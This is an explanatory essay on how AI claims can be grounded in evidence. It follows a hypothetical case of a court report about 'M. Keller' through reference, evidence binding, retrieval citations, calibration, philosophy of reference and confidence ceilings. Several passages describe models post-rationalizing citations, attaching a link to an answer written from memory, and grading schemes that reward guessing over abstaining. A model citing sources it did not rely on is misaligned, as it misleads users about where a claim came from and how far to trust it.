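# Grounding AI claims in evidence about the things they describe

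## What it means for a claim to be grounded

A claim made by an AI system is grounded when it is about an identifiable thing, and the evidence behind it is about that same thing and gives a reader reason to accept it. Grounding matters in practice because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write just as fluently about people, companies and court cases when they have no evidence, and because many products now attach links to what the models write.

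Suppose a user asks an AI system whether Maria Keller, an accountant in the Austrian city of Graz, has been convicted of fraud. The system searches the web and finds a newspaper's court report on the fraud conviction of "M. Keller, 44". The report gives no first name, occupation or home town. The system answers that Maria Keller has been convicted of fraud and links to the report, even though the report could be about someone else.

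How much is that answer worth? It depends on four questions.

*Does the name pick out one person, and does it keep doing so?* The person or thing that a name or description picks out is its referent. (Philosophers disagree about how words come to have referents, and about whether a language model's words have any.) *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats naming as a mapping from identifiers to things, with a separate value for identifiers that refer to nothing. A name has reference stability if the mapping gives the same thing at every time and for every user for whom the claim is meant. The paper is about the names of AI systems, but the definition also applies to people's names. Stability is therefore relative to a context. "Maria Keller, the accountant" may identify one person within a firm but not across a city, or may stop doing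 so next year when a second Maria Keller opens a practice.

Binding means attaching a piece of evidence to a particular referent. Any system that keeps records has to do it, and *Operational Identity* (2026) points out that such a system decides which records share a referent both through the rule it declares and through how it actually treats the records. A court archive might declare that two entries concern one person only if the dates of birth agree, while its search page groups every M. Keller together. An AI system that merges several search results into one biography also applies a rule for deciding whether they concern the same person, usually one that nobody wrote down.

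Grounding depends on how good the evidence is and whether it supports the claim. Good evidence is reliable, direct, independent and current. A court's own register is more direct than a newspaper. Two newspapers that copied the same agency story are not independent, and an article from the day of a verdict is out of date if an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Even an excellent report may not fully support the claim, for instance if the claim is that someone was convicted and the report records only a charge.

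Doubts about the name, the binding and the evidence together set a confidence ceiling, the highest confidence with which the answer may state the claim. Even a flawless court report about M. Keller gives the answer little support if there is an even chance that this is not the person in question.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole passage as a product of these steps:

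P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass a check.

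As Aboulalaâ stresses, no term in the pre-training objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a sentence is typical of the language, not that it is correct. After the words "Maria Keller, an accountant in Graz," the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including one about fraud, even if its training text never mentioned her. Post-training can add a signal for correctness, since developers may reward answers that match an answer key, but it doesn't give the model a record of where each sentence came from.

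Plausible falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations, follow fairly naturally from this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast spelling, which has patterns that a model can learn from examples, with birthdays, which have none. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones that sound just as plausible. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstention (declining to answer, or saying that the evidence does not decide the question) scores zero.

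### Retrieval and citations

One remedy is to give the model something to read. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined two components. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose own lists are most similar; theirs searched Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of a hundred words. A generator then writes an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. In one version of their design, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

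P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight of a passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. This helps with Maria Keller, because the system can use a page that was not in its training text, and its operators can replace the page without retraining. But the formula does not require the answer to follow from the passage. The generator can still write from what training stored in its parameters.

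Systems differ in how strictly they guard against this. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer designs that search, read and search again, and grades them by how strictly they tie output to evidence. Best-effort grounding only makes the passages available. Soft grounding discourages unsupported statements, through rewards in training or a round of revision, but doesn't rule them out. Hard grounding requires the system to support each claim, revise it or withhold it. Only a hard-grounded system would have to say nothing about Maria Keller for lack of a first name, and only if its test of support also covered who the report is about.

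Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation a promise about provenance, meaning that a reader who follows the link will find where the sentence came from. Most readers probably also assume that the page supports the sentence and that it is about the person they asked about. A system can print a well-formed link even when all three of these things are false.

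### Atomic claims

Longer answers mix supported statements with unsupported ones. Suppose the system writes that Maria Keller, an accountant in Graz, was convicted of fraud in 2021 and then lost her licence. A source might confirm the conviction but contain nothing about the licence, and rating the whole answer "partly supported" would not show which statement lacks support. Researchers therefore split answers into atomic claims that a person or program can check separately. *FActScore* (2023), an early and widely used method, defines an atomic claim as a short sentence conveying one piece of information, and scores a text by the share of these claims that a chosen source supports.

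The Keller sentence splits into five units: her occupation, her city, the conviction, its year and the loss of the licence. If the source supports four of them, the score is 0.8, whether the unsupported one is the city or the conviction. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, sets out the assumptions behind this score: whether the source supports a unit is beyond debate, every unit counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict. These assumptions are tolerable for an encyclopedia entry, but much less so for a criminal record that rests on conflicting newspaper stories.

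Splitting can also separate a claim from the information that identifies its subject. Nobody can check "She lost her licence" without knowing who she is. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, require a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "He was 25 years old" fails this requirement. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, though less obviously, because it doesn't say when he was that age. Adding "when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released" fixes it.

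### Truth, support, reliance and binding

Discussions of grounding often conflate four properties. Truth depends on the world, so Maria Keller either has a fraud conviction or she doesn't, whatever anyone has printed. Support means that reading the source would give someone reason to accept the claim. Reliance means that the answer actually depended on the source it cites. Binding means that the source is matched to the right referent. In each of these variants of the Keller case, one property fails while the other three hold.

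| Variant | Truth | Support | Reliance | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report is about Maria Keller and the system drew on it, but the newspaper confused the defendant with a witness. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The report is about her and records only a charge. The system turned the charge into a conviction, and a court did in fact convict her later. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The report is about her and correctly records the conviction, but the system wrote the answer from its training and added the link afterwards. | yes | yes | no | yes |
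| The report is about Martin Keller. Maria Keller happens to have a fraud conviction of her own. | yes | yes, on its wording | yes | no |

Tests that score only the final answer miss most of what grounding requires. Deswal (2026) notes in *EviScope* that a correct answer can be unsupported, come from the wrong source, or rest on insufficient evidence. Khan and Bhuyan report a case in which a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* but cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode. That page contained nothing about the actor or the film until the experimenters pasted in four words from the model's own sentence.

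Rashkin and colleagues propose testing whether a source P supports a claim by putting "According to P" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result. The test deliberately leaves open whether P is right, and they treat the quality of the source as a separate measurement. Separating the two is sensible, but it means an answer can score perfectly for support and still be full of errors copied faithfully from its source.

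Reliance is harder to see. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany, and cites a document containing that very fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document. Or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a page that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical either way. (Their term "faithful citation" covers support and reliance together, so it is narrower than reliance alone.)

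Inspecting a run more closely can't show whether the answer of an AI agent that analyses data depended on that data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof. For the complete record of any run, one can describe two agents that would both have produced it, only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. An evaluator who has only the record must give both agents the same score. A correct answer might have come from the data, from prior knowledge or from ruling out the other options, and only a run on altered evidence can distinguish these possibilities.

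If the page supports the answer, whether the system relied on it may not matter much to a user who opens the link and checks. Reliance matters more for answers that nobody checks. If the newspaper prints a correction, a system that relied on the report will change its answer when it reads the new version, while a system that wrote from memory may keep repeating the accusation against Maria Keller with a new link attached.

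Binding tends to be overlooked when people judge support. Strictly, a report about Martin Keller gives no reason to believe anything about Maria, so where binding fails, support for the claim about her fails too. In practice, a rater who compares the report with the answer sees a matching surname and a matching crime, and assumes without noticing that the two are the same person. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a mild example, in which a reader of the Harrison sentence has to use common sense to take "his album" as Harrison's album. Ristea and Mavroudis make this step explicit by splitting a claim about a named AI system into two assertions, that some system had the property when somebody tested it, and that the name still leads to that system. The Keller answer can likewise be split into the assertions that a court convicted somebody and that this person is Maria.

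### Confidence and calibration

An answer also conveys how sure the system is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a system is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the share of its answers that are right equals that level. About seventy of a hundred claims that it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is distinct from accuracy and can't be judged from a single answer. If two systems are each right nine times in ten, but only one is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, that system's users have some warning of its errors.

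A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling a solid conviction report from a doubtful one. It could, for example, attach 70% confidence to every claim and be right 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so it would be zero for this system. The stricter Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The constant 70% would score 0.21, whereas a system that gave 95% to the true claims and 5% to the false ones would score 0.0025.

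Confidence can mean the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, a figure or phrase in the answer ("I am 80% sure"), or behaviour such as hedging and refusing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these can conflict for the same model, and that users see only the text. They also separate uncertainty by its source, because the remedies differ. If the user had asked about "Maria Keller" with no city or occupation, the question would be ambiguous, and the system should abstain or ask which Maria Keller the user means. If the uncertainty comes from a report that omits a first name, another document may resolve it, and the system should keep looking.

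### Which studies bear on which property

Benchmarks measure truth by comparing answers with an answer key. Human raters and checkers judge support. Checkers are programs, often language models themselves, that assess whether a source supports a claim. The citation scores that Poudel and colleagues list under "grounding quality" also measure support, but not reliance. To study reliance, researchers run controlled experiments in which they remove, reverse or plant evidence and then run the system again. Tests of binding need namesakes and easily confused records, and tests of a name's stability need measurements repeated over time. To study calibration, researchers need many answers, each with a confidence and a known outcome. Philosophical work bears on what it takes for a name to have a referent, and probability theory on how separate doubts combine into a ceiling. Audits of search engines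 and assistants in ordinary use can estimate how often answers to the auditors' chosen questions are wrong, but usually don't isolate the cause. Documented cases show in detail how one failure affected one person, but don't provide a failure rate.

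## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

The sentence "A court convicted Maria Keller of fraud" can be false about Maria Keller only if the name in it refers to her. Nobody doubts that it does when a neighbour writes the sentence. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the name refers to her when a language model writes the sentence, because the model has never met Maria Keller or anyone else and learned its words from other words.

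### Learning words from other words

The worry is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside an AI system can mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can look up one string of characters, find another string that defines it, and look that one up in turn, without ever finding out what any of them refers to in the world. Harnad had in mind programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that combining such programs with neural networks would solve the problem.

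Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, pressed a similar point against language models. They take form to be any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning to be a relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where speakers can use e to convey i. The intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened, but the training text contains only the expressions. A model trained on that text would have to learn M without seeing the intent paired with any expression.

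In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns, and eventually cuts the line and answers in that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is an adequate reply. But when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

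Today's models give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. This doesn't strictly refute the argument, because it covers only systems that learn by predicting strings, and developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. But a failure to give practical help can no longer serve as evidence that models' words don't refer to anything. That leaves the conceptual claim that the reader would supply the meaning of the octopus's replies, however good they were.

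### The externalist reply

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree that form alone doesn't determine reference, but argue that a model gets more than form, because its training text consists of words that people have long used to talk about particular things. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

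They start with an example in which ants at a picnic happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness.

Suppose that Luke's entire information about Peano comes from an article of one sentence, which made the same mistake. The argument then goes like this:

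1. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to the person who proved incompleteness, namely Gödel.
2. Luke's message would then be true, because Gödel did prove it.
3. But the message is false, and it is false about Peano. His "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man is wrong.
4. Something other than Luke's beliefs must connect his word to Peano.

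The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that the connection is a causal chain. People give someone a name, in what he called a baptism. Others pick up the name and pass it on, until it reaches the article and then Luke. The chain leads back to Peano whatever the people along it believe. Hilary Putnam, another founder of externalism, added that speakers can defer to experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches and calls an elm a beech is wrong, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

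Luke's false belief about Peano therefore makes him wrong about Peano, and doesn't make his message a true claim about Gödel. Likewise, a neighbour who wrongly believes that Maria Keller is a convicted fraudster, and says so, spreads a falsehood about her, even if the description fits somebody else.

Suppose a model's training text included Luke's article, and the model repeats the mistake. The model has no experience of Peano, but neither does Luke, so that doesn't prevent it from referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose uses of "Peano" lead back to Peano. They lean towards yes but don't claim to have settled it. Their hardest difficulty is that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a name as the community does. Luke clearly has one and the ants clearly don't, but it is hard to say whether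 a model does. They warn against setting a standard that small children would fail.

Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to communicate through a text screen. Most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. It is less helpful on intention, because Izzy is human and readers will readily assume he has intentions.

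### Is a word's history enough?

Several critics have criticized this reply. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) calls the view that a word's history is enough to ground its reference "naïve externalism", and points out that Kripke didn't hold it. On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from.

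Ostertag's main objection is that a word's history doesn't always explain why it refers to one thing rather than another. Such an explanation has to cite a difference between the two. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks just like water but has a different composition. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because XYZ played no part in how people on Earth came to use the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present whenever people used the word for H₂O and so has the same place in the word's history. Deference to chemists doesn't easily fix this, since chemists also ask for a glass of water without meaning pure H₂O. A naïve externalist would have to explain how everyone else defers to just the right subset of chemists' uses.

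This seems right, but it applies to Luke as much as to a model. It shows that reference needs something besides history, but not whether models have it. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object from an internalist position, which explains meaning by what is in the speaker's mind. They accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions but warn against extending it to reference in general. That class seems to include personal names such as "Peano" and "Keller" but may not include words such as "fraud", and the Keller answer needs both kinds of word to refer.

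Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go furthest in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that models can't have them. To support the first premise, they imagine Sita, who mistakes a piece of sporting equipment stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", though everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must help determine which kind of bat she was talking about. They also cite Kripke's remark that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it for the emperor.

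To support the second premise, they argue that training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which, and that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. In their view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can acquire knowledge from it.

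The point about vectors holds only where a word enters the model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) explains that the model then repeatedly updates each token's representation based on the surrounding text, so "Paris" in a question about capitals ends up with a different representation from "Paris" in a sentence about Paris, Texas. This doesn't settle whether any such state amounts to an intention, but the case against intentions can't rest on there being no internal difference between the two uses.

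### Names that nobody has used before

A causal chain cannot explain how a name with no history refers to anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by defending the idea that models resemble photocopiers. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, so its reference is derivative. They argue that even a new sentence can be derivatively meaningful, as long as the model takes its words from human text and would produce gibberish if its training text were gibberish.

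They then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had called him that before. In a harder version, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so neither the names nor the parts existed beforehand.

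If the reference is derivative, some human must be its source. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and have doubts about all of them:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without that training could probably coin names just as well.
- The model's builders. But a team that built the same model for some other purpose would get the same text.
- The author of the prompt. But a random process could happen to produce the same prompt.
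- The reader. But then it is hard to see why a sentence that the wind draws in the sand doesn't refer too.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well, so the example would be evidence that models have intentions. A philosopher who rejects interpretationism need not accept this inference. The argument also rests on only one successful run of the first task and an assumption that models can do the second.

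Assistants sometimes coin names. One that finds two people called M. Keller, for example, may label them "Keller A" and "Keller B". No community has used these labels, so what they refer to depends on whether the assistant applies each one to the same person throughout the conversation.

### Vectors, selection and profiles

Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for systems that compute with vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: reference to things in the world, links to perception and movement, relations among words, mutual understanding between speakers, and links to a store of knowledge. Only the first, they argue, is essential to whether a model's internal states are about anything. (This "referential grounding" is a property of internal states. A claim's being grounded in evidence is a separate matter.)

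An internal state refers to a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature through a causal connection, and if a selection process gave it the function of carrying that information. Certain cells in a frog's eye meet both conditions for flies, because frogs whose cells detected flies were the ones that ate. Mollo and Millière argue that some language models also meet both conditions, even without a body or a camera, particularly when developers train them on human ratings that reward factual accuracy.

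They do not claim that such models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth without understanding. Reference is still useful to someone checking claims, because a claim that refers can be wrong about a specific person whether or not its producer understands it.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (written in 2026, though the journal issue is dated 2023), Cojocariu accepts that training selects but disputes what it selects for. A frog that is wrong about flies goes hungry, whereas a model loses only a rater's approval of its text, so its connection to the world comes through the rater. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

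The Mars case is a good reason to give a model current documents, but it is weaker as an argument about reference, because a person whose knowledge came entirely from old books about Earth would make the same mistake even though their words plainly refer. Cojocariu's positive view, that reference requires a personal history of encounters, suits "fire" and "dog" better than the name "Peano", since nobody alive has met Peano. Developers also reward models when their programs run, and that reward depends on what the program does rather than on a rater's opinion of the text.

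Rhee thinks both sides rely too much on the picture of a word hooking onto an object. Nobody can look inside another person's head to find such a hook, so people judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, draw sensible inferences, and recognise the city under another description. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and dispositions a referential profile, and argues that a model may acquire a derivative version from the traces that human profiles leave in text. Rhee acknowledges that the evidence from studies of models' internals is indirect.

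Rhee holds that a relation must recur across many contexts before training turns it into a stable profile. "Paris" easily meets this requirement, but an ordinary person's name may not. If a private accountant's name appears in only three or four documents, a model would probably have no profile of her, or one that mixes her with other people who share her name.

### Turning the question into measurements

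Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, don't try to explain how meaning arises. They set out what an auditor would have to measure before accepting a claim that a particular system's symbols are grounded. The auditor first declares a standard I, which gives the intended meaning of each symbol σ, and a way of measuring distance, d. If g(σ) is the meaning that the system actually gives the symbol, the error is

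ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))

Quigley and Maynard try this on a simple agent that moves around a ten-by-ten plane. It knows two colour words, which stand for landmarks, and four direction words, which stand for steps of length one. A command such as RED WEST means the point one step west of the red landmark, so the rule for combining words is addition. The agent succeeds if it ends up within 0.5 of the target. They trained it on six of the eight possible commands and withheld BLUE EAST and RED WEST.

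| Clause | What the auditor checks | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Do the mechanisms belong to the system, and did it acquire them through its own learning? | Yes, through training |
| Atomic accuracy | How far is each single word from its intended meaning? | At most 0.098 (WEST) |
| Composite accuracy | How far is each two-word command from its intended meaning? | Seven of eight succeed; RED WEST misses by 0.580 |
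| Causal contribution | Does success depend on a chosen mechanism, and did training keep the mechanism for that reason? | It depends on the mechanism; the reason is unknown |
| Robustness | How far can a small disturbance of the internal state shift the meaning? | Up to 0.840 for a disturbance of size 0.5; 0.095 on average over random directions |
| Composition | Does the meaning of a combination follow from its parts, including in new combinations? | Off by at most 0.062 on trained commands and by 0.670 on RED WEST; one of two withheld commands succeeds |

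The agent fails on RED WEST even though it knows both words. Adding its meaning for RED to its meaning for WEST gives a result inside the success region, but its response to the whole command falls outside. The error therefore arises in the combination, which an auditor who saw only "seven out of eight" could not know.

Descriptions of people also combine terms. A system might handle "Keller", "accountant" and "Graz" well enough separately but still identify the wrong person when they occur together, so good results on single names are weak evidence of how well it handles fuller descriptions.

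The clause on causal contribution bears on Mollo and Millière's theory. When Quigley and Maynard switched off the mechanism that takes in the direction word, all seven successes disappeared. This shows that the trained agent's successes depend on the mechanism, but not that training kept it because it led to success. Training may have favoured it merely for bringing the agent closer to the target. Mollo and Millière's second condition is a historical claim of this kind. If the history remains uncertain for a toy agent whose every component can be inspected, nobody is likely to establish it soon for a commercial language model.

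Researchers often fit a separate program to read meanings out of a model's vectors. Under the provenance clause, Quigley and Maynard count such a program as part of the measuring instrument, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model itself uses those meanings.

The audit is limited because it uses only eight commands and has no pass mark for most clauses. Its results also depend on the declared standard, so a system could pass even if that standard was wrong. The paper gives no general verdict on language models and recommends separate profiles for particular systems and tasks.

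### What this settles about Maria Keller

If the externalists are right, the user's "Maria Keller" refers to an accountant in Graz through a chain of earlier uses, and the newspaper's "M. Keller" refers in the same way to the defendant, Martin. The theory doesn't guarantee that two names refer to the same person just because both refer. Since reference requires so little knowledge, a system could refer to Maria even if all its evidence were about Martin.

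Shared names also cause trouble for externalism. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a version on which a model's word refers to the dominant source of the information behind it. On this version, if a famous boxer dominates the training text for "Muhammad", a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a model's words may have less determinate reference than a person's, because its training text comes from so many communities.

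Even if the sceptics are right and the name in the answer refers to nothing, the user will still read the answer as a statement about Maria Keller, and a landlord who reads it may turn her away. The way to find out whether the court report is about her is still to compare the defendant's date of birth and address with hers.

The dispute also doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. If a model's words don't refer to anything, that is as true of its correct statements about Maria Keller as of its false ones.

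## How far weak grounding should limit confidence

If the court report might be about some other M. Keller, the answer to the user has to be less confident. The size of the reduction can be calculated from the probability that the report is about Maria Keller, the probability that she has a fraud conviction if it is, and the probability that she has one if it isn't.

### Deriving the ceiling

Let C be the claim that Maria Keller has a fraud conviction, and let B be the statement that the report is about her. C can be true in two ways that exclude each other. Either the report is about her and she has a conviction, or the report is about someone else and she happens to have one anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives the law of total probability. With b for the probability of B,

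P(C) = b × P(C | B) + (1 − b) × P(C | not B)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the report is about her. If it is, the claim is 95% likely to be true, which leaves some room for a newspaper error or a successful appeal. If it isn't, the report tells us nothing about her, and the probability is the share of people like her who have a fraud conviction, say 1%. (All three figures are invented for the example.) Then

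0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.665 + 0.003 = 0.668

This is the highest confidence the system should have in the Keller answer. A more reliable newspaper would hardly raise it, since even an infallible report would give only 0.703, whereas certainty that the report is about her would give 0.95. A system with time for one more search should therefore check the defendant's identity.

Suppose the search finds the court's register, and the defendant's date of birth matches Maria Keller's. That might raise b to 0.98 and the ceiling to about 0.93. A b of 0.98 is fairly cautious because it assumes the wrong M. Keller would appear to match about one time in 21. Two people of the same age share a birthday only about one time in 365, and the difference allows for errors in the records. A clear mismatch would lower b to nearly zero and the confidence to about 0.01.

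Finding the same agency story in a second newspaper leaves b at 0.7. The paper would have printed the same words whoever the defendant was, so the copy is no more likely if the report is about Maria Keller than if it isn't. The copy doesn't raise the 0.95 either, because it repeats any mistakes in the original.

The starting value of b depends on how many people the report could describe. If ten people in the newspaper's area fit "M. Keller, 44" equally well, b is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.104. How the system found the report also matters. A search for "Keller fraud" will return a fraud story about any Keller who has one, so finding such a story is weak evidence that it concerns the right person.

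### Towards the base rate, not towards zero

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

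Guessing that one paper in a thousand has a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and a paper can have a serious flaw without being retracted.

Here doubt about the evidence makes the event more likely, because the evidence was a reason to think it very unlikely. In general, doubt moves confidence towards the level that would be reasonable without the evidence. For a fraud conviction that level is low. For the claim that Maria Keller went to school it is about 0.99. If a profile of an "M. Keller" mentions her schooldays, and there is an even chance that the profile is of Maria, the result is

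0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.9945

The system can state this claim with confidence, but it shouldn't cite the profile, which has added less than half a percentage point.

When evidence counts against a claim, weak grounding puts a floor under the claim's probability instead of a ceiling over it. For example, a user might ask whether Maria Keller's record is clean. If an unfavorable report were certainly about her, the probability that her record is clean would be 0.05. Doubt about whether the report is about her raises that probability to 0.332.

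A similar point holds when the evidence is missing altogether. In *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, Li and Song (2026) consider systems that check answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. In their example, a system is asked when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won baseball's World Series. The part of the graph it retrieves links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but lacks the link from the Giants to 2014. That part would be the same whether the Giants last won in 2014 or in another year, so no rule that uses only the retrieved graph can accept every true answer that lacks a link and reject every false one.

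A hard rule, which rejects any answer without a supporting path, gives 2014 a probability of zero. Li and Song's soft alternative multiplies the model's prior probability for each candidate answer by a penalty:

new probability ∝ prior × e^(−λE)

E measures how badly the answer fits the graph, and λ sets how much the graph counts. As long as E is finite, the answer keeps some probability and the system can search again. The method also requires reliable counter-evidence to count against an answer more than absence of support does. The prior is the weak point here. It comes from the language model, which learned what sentences are typical, so falling back on it isn't the same as falling back on a real base rate.

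### Three rules for combining doubts

An assessor without a base rate might use either the smallest of the probabilities or their product as a shortcut. The table compares both shortcuts with the full formula.

| Case | Minimum | Product | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud conviction: 0.7 that the report is about her, 0.95 if it is, 0.01 if not | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| Schooling: 0.5 that the profile is of her, 0.999 if it is, 0.99 if not | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
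| Catastrophe: 0.999 that the argument is sound, one in a billion if it is, one in a thousand if not | one in a billion | just under one in a billion | just over one in a million |

Multiplying works well for the conviction because few people have one, and it is a decent shortcut for a rare accusation against a private person. It fails badly for schooling and the catastrophe, since it treats the claim as false whenever the evidence fails.

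The two shortcuts, taking the minimum and multiplying, also make different assumptions about how failures are related. Suppose an answer depends on four things, each 90% likely to hold. The minimum, 0.9, is the correct chance that all four hold only if they always fail together. The product, 0.656, is correct if they fail independently. If no two ever fail at once, the chance is 0.6. An assessor who doesn't know how the failures are related can only place the chance between 0.6 and 0.9.

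Retrieval failures tend to occur together. Li and Song point out that a system that misses the entity it should start from can lose everything linked to that entity. A system that opens the page for the wrong Keller will get the employer, home town and conviction all wrong. Multiplying the probabilities that each of the three is right, as if they were independent, would therefore make the answer look less reliable than it is.

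Ord and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the probability that the background theory is adequate, the probability that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the probability that the calculation is correct if both are adequate. The product is exact no matter how the failures are related. For Maria Keller, the assessor would estimate the chance that the user's description identifies one person, then the chance that the report is about that person if it does, and so on.

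The full formula is misleading when its inputs are guesses but its output looks like a measurement. If the assessor can only place b between 0.5 and 0.9, the ceiling for the fraud claim is between 0.48 and 0.86, and the answer should give that range.

### Probability and weight

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way.

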